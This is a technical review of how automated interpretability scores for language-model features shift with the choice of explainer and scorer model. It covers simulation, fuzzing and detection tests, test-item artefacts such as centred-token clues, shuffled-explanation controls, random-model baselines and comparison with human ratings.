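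The test items are a more likely cause. The human explanations score no better than Llama 70B's on fuzzing and detection. On simulation, which demands more detail, their median score is 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama 70B's, in line with the earlier finding that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4. This suggests that the human explanations contain information that the yes-or-no tests don't use. The uncertainty of the simulation medians is hard to judge, though, because the quartiles given for the human explanations, 0.32 and 0.39, may not describe the spread across features. That range is surprisingly narrow, given that individual features discussed in the paper score from 0.04 to 0.73.

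EleutherAI made detection harder by taking the non-activating examples from features whose directions are close to that of the feature under test, instead of using random passages. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80 per cent to about the level of guessing. Flaws in the explanations don't account for all of the fall, because similar features are often active on the same text and EleutherAI didn't filter out such cases. But the explanations were also too vague to separate similar contexts. An explainer that wrote more precise explanations could score much higher on these examples, though it would gain little on random passages.

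The explainer's instructions may also cause a better explainer to score about the same as a worse one. Paulo and colleagues ask for a short explanation and forbid lists of possible explanations. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, an explainer that notices both has no good way to report them. Puri and colleagues likewise ask for one common concept, and tell the explainer to answer that it found none if the examples have no coherent theme.

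### Explainers trained to score well

Training can also improve an explainer without making it larger. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with the 8B explainer that wrote them. According to Puri and colleagues, the team generated several descriptions for each neuron from 10 to 20 of its most activating samples, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the descriptions that scored best in simulation. The resulting explainer outperformed GPT-4o mini, and Choi and colleagues report that, on automated metrics, its descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's.

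Choosing the best of several descriptions raises the score even when all of them are equally good. Suppose the measured scores of ten equally good descriptions differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure). The highest score will be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.08, above the average. Scoring the winner again on new text removes this gain, but not any gain from wording that happens to suit the simulator. An explainer trained on the winners can learn to produce such wording every time. In the sum of effects, this training raises $E$ and also raises $(ER)$ for one particular scorer.

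Puri and colleagues found signs of this when they tested about 1,000 of the descriptions with FADE. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. One description, about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", had a simulation score of 0.77 but a purity close to zero, because the neuron also responds to the word "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code.

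Puri and colleagues' descriptions did much better than Choi and colleagues' on responsiveness and purity, and slightly worse on clarity. Puri and colleagues accept that differences in the data may account for part of the gap. They wrote their descriptions from the same collection of text that supplied the test passages, while Choi and colleagues used chat logs and web pages.

### Explainers matched to the subject

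The explainers discussed so far all read examples of text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead gave their explainers a feature's direction and never showed them the text that activates the feature. For each SAE feature they took from Llama 3.1 8B, they inserted the direction into the explainer's input in place of an ordinary token, together with a question about its meaning. They fine-tuned each explainer to answer with the feature's existing description on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features.

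The team wanted to know whether a model can explain its own features better than other models can. The "self-explainer" is a fine-tuned copy of the subject, which itself stays unchanged. Because models represent information differently, the explainers that differed most from the subject also needed a linear map from its directions to their own. The team trained this map along with the rest of the explainer. For Llama 3.1 70B, they tried one map that started from random values and another that was first trained to bring the two models' activations on the same text close together.

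One fine-tuned simulator scored all the explanations. Transluce, the research lab where several of the team worked, has published a simulator for the study. The test used 1,550 SAE features left out of training, along with two types of input the explainers were not trained on, which were raw activations from the subject model and differences between activations on paired inputs.

| Explainer for Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | Raw activations | Activation differences |
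|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random starting map | 0.395 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned starting map | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.206 |

The subject model and those closely related to it did best overall, and with a random starting map the 70B model did worse than models about a ninth of its size. The team had the resources for only a less demanding form of fine-tuning on the 70B model, but this doesn't explain its poor result, since the 8B model scored slightly higher with that form (0.456 on SAE features). An explainer's similarity to the subject predicted its score fairly well. Li and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's activation patterns on SAE features followed the subject's, and found 94 per cent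 for Llama 3 8B and about zero for Qwen3 8B.

With the aligned map, the 70B model matched the self-explainer on SAE features, so its earlier deficit there came mostly from poor translation between the two models. On raw activations, the 70B model remained well behind.

A model isn't always the best explainer of its own features. Li and colleagues had several models explain features of Gemma 2 9B, then used a language model to judge how well each explanation matched the feature's Neuronpedia description. Explanations from Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 0.57, those from Gemma itself 0.43, and those from Llama 3.1 8B 0.34. The Neuronpedia descriptions are an imperfect standard, since Llama's explanations of its own features scored higher than they did in simulation (0.451 versus 0.433).

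These results come from explainers that read directions in the subject model's internal representations. A model that reads text excerpts, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2, has no access to those representations, so Li and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to expect Llama 70B to be especially good at explaining Llama features from excerpts.

Another task in the same paper gives the clearest evidence that the best explainer depends on the subject. An activation inside the subject was replaced with one from a different input, and the explainer had to predict whether the subject's output would change, and to what. Two models each explained both subjects, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer got the whole answer right.

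| Subject | Qwen3 8B as explainer | Llama 3.1 8B as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 48.6 |

Qwen's explanations score 9.9 points higher than Llama's when Qwen is the subject, but 6.9 points lower when Llama is. If the explainers differed only in general strength, one would lead by the same amount on both subjects. The choice of explainer also affects how the subjects compare. Qwen appears easier to explain than Llama by 22.3 points if Qwen explains both, 5.5 points if Llama explains both, and 15.4 points if each explains itself.

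The explainer's general ability also matters, sometimes more than whether it is the same model as the subject. In a third task, explainers predicted how the subject's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen did this better than Llama even when Llama was the subject, getting 33.1 per cent of answers right compared with Llama's 18.2 per cent.

If a study gave each subject its own matched explainer, its scores would therefore mix $S$ with $E$ and $(SE)$, because the explainer would change with the subject. Using one such explainer for all subjects would favour the subjects it resembles. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a fine-tuned model receives an SAE feature's direction at one of its internal layers and writes an explanation without seeing any activating text. An adapter first converts directions from a different model into the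 explainer's own representation, which would let a researcher keep the same explainer for several subjects. However, the adapter would have to suit each subject, and a poor adapter could lower a subject's scores, as the random starting map did for Llama 70B.

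## What happens when only the scorer is changed

If two scorers read the same explanations of the same features, any difference between their scores comes from how they read the explanations. In the sum of effects, the difference in mean scores is $R_2 - R_1$ plus the changes in $(SR)$, $(ER)$ and $(SER)$. Paulo and colleagues ran this experiment for simulation, fuzzing and detection. The table gives median scores, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

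| Scorer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) |

### Simulation

According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the 2023 experiments by Bills and colleagues, larger simulators performed better but did not match humans. The comparison with humans may not hold for models later than GPT-4.

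In the table, replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the scorer raises the median simulation score by 0.03, and replacing Llama 70B with Claude adds another 0.04. Using Claude instead of Llama 70B as the explainer adds only 0.01. For simulation scores, the choice between Claude and Llama 70B therefore seems to matter more for scoring explanations than for writing them, although both comparisons use only about 100 features.

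Explanations probably score higher with Claude as the simulator at least partly because Claude interprets them better. Paulo and colleagues compared how simulation and the other tests ranked 100 features. When Claude replaced Llama 70B as simulator, the rank correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Fewer random errors would raise these correlations, whereas a uniform increase in scores would not.

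Changing the simulator can also change how predictions are calculated. In the procedure of Bills and colleagues, the simulator assigns a probability to each number on a scale from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average weighted by those probabilities. If 0 and 10 are equally likely, the prediction is 5. If the provider withholds the probabilities, the simulator has to write out a single number, which in this case would be 0 or 10. Single numbers are usually noisier than averages, so if Claude wrote out single numbers while Llama's predictions were averages, the difference of 0.04 understates Claude's advantage.

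### A simulator trained for the task

Choi and colleagues wanted to score 25 candidate descriptions for the positive direction and 25 for the negative direction of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Prompting a large model to simulate them all would have been too slow and expensive, so they fine-tuned a copy of the 8B model to do it. Their simulator reads a description and a passage, and outputs a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.

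The team trained the simulator in two stages. In the first, they used about 2,100 neurons and paired each passage with the neuron's true activations and a randomly chosen description of the neuron, good or bad. They then used the resulting simulator to pick the best description for each of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained the final simulator on these neurons and their chosen descriptions.

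To compare their automated descriptions with a human expert's, they scored both sets for 100 neurons, once with the fine-tuned simulator and once with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, prompted using Bills and colleagues' method.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Switching simulators changes the average scores by 0.23 and 0.21, while switching the source of the descriptions changes them by only 0.06 and 0.04. The smaller model gives the higher scores, so size is a poor predictor of how scorers behave when their training differs.

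The two sources rank in the same order under both simulators, and both average scores are about 38 per cent lower with the prompted simulator than with the fine-tuned one. Random noise would lower both averages by the same proportion if the ratio of noise to signal were the same for both sources. The ranking is less stable for individual neurons. The automated description scores higher for 75 of the 100 neurons under the fine-tuned simulator and for 65 under the prompted one.

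Better reading of the descriptions may not explain all of the increase in scores. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator patterns linking descriptions to activations that people could not interpret. Suppose neurons in this model tend to be most active on the last token of a phrase. A simulator trained on thousands of these neurons could learn to put its highest prediction there even if the description doesn't mention position. It would then score higher than a perfect reader who had only the description. To discourage such shortcuts, Choi and colleagues suggest training simulators on the activations that people would predict from a description.

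The simulator also makes this study hard to compare with the original by Bills and colleagues. Choi and colleagues point out that their scores are much higher than the original ones, which averaged 0.151. For the 100 neurons in the table, the gap is 0.46, and scoring with the prompted Llama 70B halves it. The rest could come from the subject model, the text, the explainer, choosing the best of 25 descriptions, or the remaining difference between Llama 70B and GPT-4 as simulators.

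### Detection and fuzzing

Claude and Llama 70B have the same median fuzzing score, and Claude's median detection score is 0.02 lower. That difference is too small to show which model is the better scorer. Llama 70B may also have had an advantage, because its scores match those of the standard pipeline, where it also wrote the explanations. Testing whether Llama 70B scores better with its own explanations would require both models to score explanations written by each.

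Scorers with similar medians can still differ elsewhere in the distribution. On detection, the lower quartile is 0.58 for Claude and 0.63 for Llama 70B. A researcher who discarded every feature with a detection score below 0.60 would therefore lose more than a quarter of the features with Claude as the scorer, but less than a quarter with Llama.

With Llama 8B as the scorer, fuzzing scores are 0.06 lower and detection scores are 0.04 lower. The paper gives the same figures for Llama 8B as the explainer, so they may be a copying error. The simulation quartiles differ between the two roles, so this doubt doesn't apply to simulation. Paulo and colleagues also state in their main text that smaller scorers give lower fuzzing and detection scores. EleutherAI likewise found in its 2024 post that the scorer's size affected both scores when the explanation stayed the same.

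EleutherAI added that the scores of differently sized scorers are correlated, and suggested estimating a calibration curve to convert one scorer's results into another's. The error model described earlier implies a simple curve. If each scorer has a constant $J$, then

$$\text{score}_2 = 0.5 + (\text{score}_1 - 0.5)\,\frac{J_2}{J_1},$$

so a weaker scorer should lower the highest scores the most. The table doesn't show this pattern. From Llama 70B to Llama 8B, detection falls by 0.04 at the median and at both quartiles, while fuzzing falls by 0.07 at the lower quartile and only 0.05 at the upper one. If the 8B figures are right, the small scorer has particular trouble with features that already score badly, and a single conversion factor would overstate their scores.

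The embedding score was less sensitive to model size. Paulo and colleagues used an encoder with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion didn't improve the scores significantly, though they think this hasn't been investigated enough.

### Why yes-or-no scores may level off sooner

Paulo and colleagues attribute Claude's advantage on simulation to the task's greater complexity, but they don't test this explanation. What follows is an inference from how the scores work.

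One of the paper's examples is a Gemma feature whose explanation describes words that connect clauses or indicate movement. In one passage, the feature is active on "to close down", but the simulator missed this phrase and instead predicted activity on "waited" and on a later "to". The feature's simulation score was 0.04. In a detection test, a scorer that made the same mistake would still answer 1, meaning that the feature is active somewhere in the passage. A scorer that found the right phrase would also answer 1, so switching to it would raise the simulation score but not the detection score.

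The explanation also limits how high a yes-or-no score can go. Under the error model, replacing a scorer with a flawless one adds $(b - 0.5)(1 - J)$ to the balanced accuracy. If an explanation has $b = 0.80$ and a scorer has $J = 0.90$ (invented values), the gain is only 0.03. In simulation, the explanation usually leaves out how strong the activation is and exactly where it falls. A stronger model may be able to fill in some of this from its general knowledge of language, so simulation scores can keep rising as the scorer improves, even with the same explanation.

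How soon scores level off as the scorer gets stronger should depend on how hard the items are. EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing put the wrong marks in passages that did activate the feature. Llama 3 70B was very poor at rejecting these wrongly marked items, and the team suspected that the task was too hard for it. A stronger scorer could still do much better on them, even though the answers are only yes or no. If difficulty does matter in this way, Claude should outscore Llama 70B on such items and match it on easy ones.

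### Raters and judges in other methods

Puri and colleagues tested different evaluating models in FADE by comparing their ratings with GPT-4o's. Each model rated whether a concept was absent from a passage, partly present or clearly present. For the passages GPT-4o put in each class, the table shows the percentage that each model rated the same way.

| Evaluating model | Absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
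|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |

Agreement generally improves with size among the Llama models, and the team concludes that models smaller than 8B probably can't give the best results. The team considers Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini comparable overall, but they make different errors. GPT-4o mini is better at recognising when a concept is absent, and Llama 70B when one is clearly present.

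Whether Llama 70B or GPT-4o mini looks better depends on how the errors are weighted. GPT-4o rated the concept absent in about 85 per cent of the passages, so a simple count of agreements favours GPT-4o mini. If the absent and clearly present classes count equally and a rating of "partly present" counts as an error in both, Llama 70B does better, with a $J$ of 0.81 against 0.73 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's ratings may themselves be wrong, and GPT-4o mini may share some of its errors because the same company trained both. The test compares only ratings, so it doesn't show how much FADE's final scores would change with a different evaluating model.

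*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used two much newer models, describes what activates an SAE feature, what the feature makes the subject model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the descriptions, revised them in up to ten rounds and judged whether they passed. To guard against a model favouring its own work, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol also judge the final descriptions of 250 features, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing DeepSeek's scores or reasons.

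The check covered an output score and a functional score, not detection or fuzzing scores. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature and record which tokens become more or less likely to come next, and the judge marks the tokens that fit the description. Promoted tokens that fit raise the score, suppressed tokens that fit lower it, and 0.5 is a pass. For the functional score, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the described connection between the feature's input and its output, and 4 is a pass.

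| GPT-5.6 Sol compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Same pass decision | 87.1% | 80.4% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.783 | 0.710 |
| Rank correlation | 0.811 | 0.649 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.129 | 0.531 |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that pass decisions are reasonably stable and that the functional score is more sensitive to the judge. The second point makes sense because the functional score is entirely the judge's rating, while measured changes in the subject model's predictions limit the judge's influence on the output score.

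The agreement percentages are weaker evidence than the correlations that the two models were responding to the same qualities. Under DeepSeek, 80 per cent of the features passed all the tests, so at least 80 per cent passed each one. A judge that passed every description would therefore have agreed with DeepSeek at least 80 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the functional score.

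Many features also score close to the pass thresholds. Raising the functional threshold from 4 to 5 would cut the share of features passing all the tests from 80 to 16.4 per cent, so most of the passing features have a functional score of exactly 4. If a second judge gave one of these a 3, it would fail. The paper doesn't report which judge was stricter, so the check can't show whether DeepSeek favoured descriptions that it had revised to meet its own standards.

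The team didn't repeat the input score, the score closest to detection. For that score, a language model writes passages that should or should not activate the feature, and the researchers run them through the subject model. Switching the language model would therefore change the test passages as well as the model reading the explanation.

### Why studies end up with different scorers

Cost is one reason. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time.

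| Method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Token-by-token simulation with Claude costs over 370 times as much as detection with Llama 70B. The SAEs that the team studied in Gemma 2 9B have 131,000 features each and cover 42 layers, for a total of about 5.5 million features. Scoring all of them would cost about $32,000 using detection with Llama 70B and about $12 million using token-by-token simulation with Claude. A team that wants simulation scores has a strong reason to use a small sample, a cheaper simulator or both.

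Access to probabilities also limits the choice of scorer. All-at-once simulation puts the whole passage into the prompt with a placeholder beside each token. The model processes the prompt once, and the researchers read off the probability of each number from 0 to 10 at every placeholder. Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the leading closed models don't supply probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which this method requires. Outside researchers therefore can't use the method priced at $31,500 for Claude. They have to use either an open model or the token-by-token method.

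Fine-tuning an open model avoids both problems. Choi and colleagues spent $5,174 on simulation for all 458,752 neurons, with 25 descriptions for each direction of each neuron. This is about $23 per 100,000 descriptions, though each description was scored on 25 excerpts instead of 100 passages. Their simulator made a very large study affordable, but it also gave scores more than 0.2 higher than the prompted Llama 70B did.

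Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier result about steering, which means changing a feature's activation to push the subject model's output towards a concept. The earlier study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini because the benchmark they were following, AxBench, specifies it. They did not find the improvement that the earlier study reported. The subject model, the instructions and the rule for choosing the steering strength also differed, so they could not say how much of the discrepancy was due to the judge.

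## Whether a higher score means the explanation was used

When the explanation stays the same, a stronger scorer may get a higher score because it applies the explanation more accurately. It may also use patterns in how the pipeline builds the test items, which would raise its score even if the explanation were useless. Researchers can check for this in two main ways. They can score a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts the answers only from how the items were built. They can also give the scorer a different feature's explanation and see whether the score falls sharply.

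### Clues in fuzzing items

Chen sampled 500 random features from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and examined the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for them. Each feature has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages. The activating passages are 17-token excerpts cut around the strongest activation, which falls on the centre (ninth) token in 91.3 per cent of them. The pipeline marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the passage's maximum, so it almost always marks the centre token. Non-activating passages have no active tokens, so the pipeline marks randomly chosen positions instead. It restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so it keeps choosing the same positions, which almost never include the centre.

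A rule that answers 1 whenever the centre token carries a mark has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these items, while the language models that scored them averaged 0.838. A rule that uses only the number of marks gets 0.969, because activating passages have 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones have 3.6.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer the version and seed. The seed affects only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those marks fell at random instead, about a fifth of the non-activating passages would have a mark on the centre token, and the centre rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language model on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not statistically significant. The result for the rule based on the number of marks is more certain because that rule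 doesn't use their positions.

Other pipelines contain different clues to the correct answer. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the strongest activation can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. A rule that counts the marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, although this result covers just 12 features. EleutherAI's current code always marks one specific position in wrongly marked passages, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Detection shows passages without marks, so none of these rules apply to it.

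Chen also gives a formula for the best score that any rule based on the marks can reach:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the marking patterns differ between the two kinds of item. It is 0 if the patterns are equally common in both and 1 if they never overlap. A pipeline could bring it to zero by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage for the same feature. Chen derived this method but didn't build items with it.

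### Whether the scorers followed the clues

In the stored runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 as a scorer and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812, each with one run per feature. Chen kept only the explanation with the most stored runs for each feature, so both models almost certainly read the same explanations, though the paper doesn't say so outright. If so, the gap of 0.052 is due to the scorers, but it doesn't show whether Gemini read the explanations better or made better use of the clues.

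The most direct evidence comes from items where following the centre clue gives the wrong answer. Among the first 50 features in the SAE, Chen found 16 such items for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the centre token, and five were non-activating passages with a mark there. Llama 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each got 14 right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 15.

The scorers also rejected many items they should have accepted based on the clue. When the centre token of an activating passage was marked, Llama 70B accepted the item only 69 per cent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 79 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 76 per cent. All three would have scored higher if they had followed the clue.

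This rules out complete reliance on the centre clue, but not occasional use. A scorer that accepts 9 of 11 items could have a true acceptance rate from about 48 to 98 per cent. The five non-activating items also depend on the inferred seed.

The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. All three scorers tended to do better on features where the mark-count rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have been using the number of marks, or features that are active on a single token may be easier to explain. Extra marks can also help a scorer that uses only the explanation. If an item is correct only when every marked token fits, four wrong marks give the scorer four chances to notice a mistake.

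### Passages and tokens in a simulation score

In simulation scoring, a simulator can also raise its score by predicting which passages activate the feature, even if it can't tell which tokens do, because the correlation pools all tokens from all passages. This could happen with the invented feature that is active on "on" before a day or date, given one passage that activates it and one that doesn't.

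| Token | They | met | on | Monday | Add | salt | and | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These predictions contain no information about which token in the first passage is active, yet their correlation with the true activations is 0.38.

Chen splits the pooled correlation into a within-passage part and a between-passage part:

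$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens' values, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. We write $v$ for the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and $\hat v$ for the same share in the predictions. In the example, the predictions are constant within each passage, so the within-passage part of the score is zero. The predicted passage averages equal the true ones, so $r_b = 1$ and the score is $\sqrt{v}$, the highest possible for predictions that are constant within each passage.

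Chen applied this to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, with its top-and-random test sets. Knowing only each passage's true average activation would give a mean score of 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five most activating passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see this order, but its score is still lower than one that requires no knowledge of the explanation.

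Jev, a newer commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.197 on the same explanations and passages, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. The between-passage part accounts for 0.027 of this lead and the within-passage part for 0.010, so Jev was mainly better at judging which passages were active. This is the skill that detection tests, and it doesn't require finding the active token. By rank correlation, which ignores the size of the activations, Jev had no lead over GPT-4 (0.074 against 0.083).

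The comparison isn't perfectly even. Jev was given whole passages, while GPT-4 was given only the text up to the token it was predicting. Restricting Jev in the same way on 100 neurons lowered its score only from 0.185 to 0.182. Jev's training data are also undisclosed and may have included OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023.

### Shuffled explanations

If a scorer relies only on clues, swapping the explanations between features should leave its score unchanged. Chen tested this on OpenAI's passages and on a new set of 64-token windows of natural text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On the new set, guessing the same position for every feature scored only 0.015, even when the best position was picked after seeing the answers.

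| Scorer | Test set | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Natural text, 49 GPT-2 small features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural text, 49 GPT-2 small features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | OpenAI's passages, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |

Both scorers needed the right explanation. With shuffled explanations, Jev and Llama 8B score almost the same on natural text, so Jev's lead there appears only with the right explanation. Most of Jev's score on natural text (0.285) comes from within passages. These results are the best evidence that a stronger scorer can get a higher score by making better use of the explanation, though they cover only 49 features of one SAE.

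In a stricter comparison, Chen used the true activations to choose the best position for each feature. This baseline scored 0.171 on average. Jev beat it on 38 of the 49 features, while Llama 8B beat it on only 25. Two small open models built on the same principle as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 on OpenAI's neurons, no better than with shuffled explanations. Chen reports no shuffled control for GPT-4, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4's 0.160 score depended on the explanation.

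Jev's detection score fell from 0.803 to 0.504 when Chen shuffled the explanations. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar control with random explanations, but they don't report the results separately for each scorer.

A low shuffled score doesn't prove that the clues had no effect. Suppose an explanation fits three tokens in a passage, and the scorer picks the one nearest the centre. An unrelated explanation fits none of the tokens, so the scorer predicts zero everywhere without using the position clue. The clue would then raise the score for the right explanation without affecting the shuffled score.

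Jev's results are consistent with this. On Neuronpedia's centred passages it scored 0.478 with the right explanation, 0.147 more than on natural text, but only about 6 per cent of that score remained when the explanations were shuffled. The two sets also differ in length and in their mix of active and inactive passages, so the clue may not have caused the higher score. Length alone probably didn't cause it either, because Jev scored 0.476 on longer passages that Chen made by joining four centred ones, which left the peaks in predictable places. Features ranked fairly similarly on the centred passages and on natural text (rank correlation 0.732), and Chen's test didn't show that the clue had changed their order.

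Training a scorer on such items makes the problem worse. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens were active in Neuronpedia's centred passages, and it scored 0.526 on features left out of training. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On natural text, the version trained with explanations scored only 0.193. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, which gave much higher scores than a prompted Llama 70B, was trained on different data, so we can't assume these figures apply to it. A control with shuffled descriptions would show how much the simulator's scores depend on them.

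### Features of untrained models

A scorer can also use the explanation properly and still give a high score to a feature of little interest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random model. The first kind used Pythia's published weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

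As a control, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same token looked different every time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations for 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing and detection scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

The random models scored close to the trained ones in many settings, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues plot the averages without listing them, but they give scores for some randomly sampled features of the largest model. Sixteen features from the trained version had fuzzing scores between 0.63 and 0.99, averaging 0.85. Features from the noise control scored between about 0.46 and 0.57. But the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores differed between trained and random single-layer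 models.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats each word consistently, so an SAE can find features that are active on only one word. In one untrained model, for example, a feature was active on "papers" and the explainer correctly named the word. Such an explanation is easy to write and apply. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Some features in the trained models had both a wide spread and a high score, but none in the random models did.

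The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is not evidence that a model has learned anything complex. It doesn't show that Llama 70B didn't use the explanations, and the noise control suggests that it did. Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's code, and Chen found that wrongly marked items in that code always carry a mark in the same place. If their version had this flaw, Llama 70B didn't rely on it when the explanation was no help, because otherwise the noise control would have scored well above 0.5.

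Scores rose with model size for both the trained and the random models, so this trend can appear even when the model is untrained. Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rose because the larger models had larger SAEs with more specific features.

When Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random directions, rather than a randomised model, its features had median scores of only 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. These scores can therefore detect a useless SAE, even though they may not detect an untrained subject model.

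Heap and colleagues used a single evaluator throughout and note that others might behave differently. A stronger explainer or scorer might help most with the trained models' more complex features, since single-word features leave little room for improvement. The gap between trained and random models would then grow as the evaluator got stronger, but nobody has reported that comparison.

### High scores for wrong explanations

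A bad explanation can also score well because the test passages are too easy. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8 with GPT-4. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL. The neuron being explained was active on only 64 per cent of them. They also collected text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50 per cent of it fitted the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed faulty ones.

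One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

As in detection, random passages seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad, and the score from GPT-4's simulations used only five random passages and five highly activating ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5 per cent, and using a stronger simulator than GPT-4 wouldn't raise it.

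The explanations were still much better than chance. Huang and colleagues combine the two percentages into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which averaged 0.56 for the real explanations and zero for randomly assigned ones. The test is also stricter than simulation because it counts any activation above zero. Among these neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. This is weak evidence about simulation scores in general, because all the neurons scored above 0.8, and even a good measure might not predict the differences within such a narrow range.

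Another test replaced groups of neurons' activations with those from a different input to see whether the model's output changed as the explanations implied. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. A simulation score measures only whether an explanation predicts a neuron's activity, so a neuron can score well without having much effect on the output.

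### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on a language model. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations matched a total of about 700 passages of text, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes which tokens were active). The researchers averaged the ratings for each feature and compared them with the automated scores.

| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
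|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
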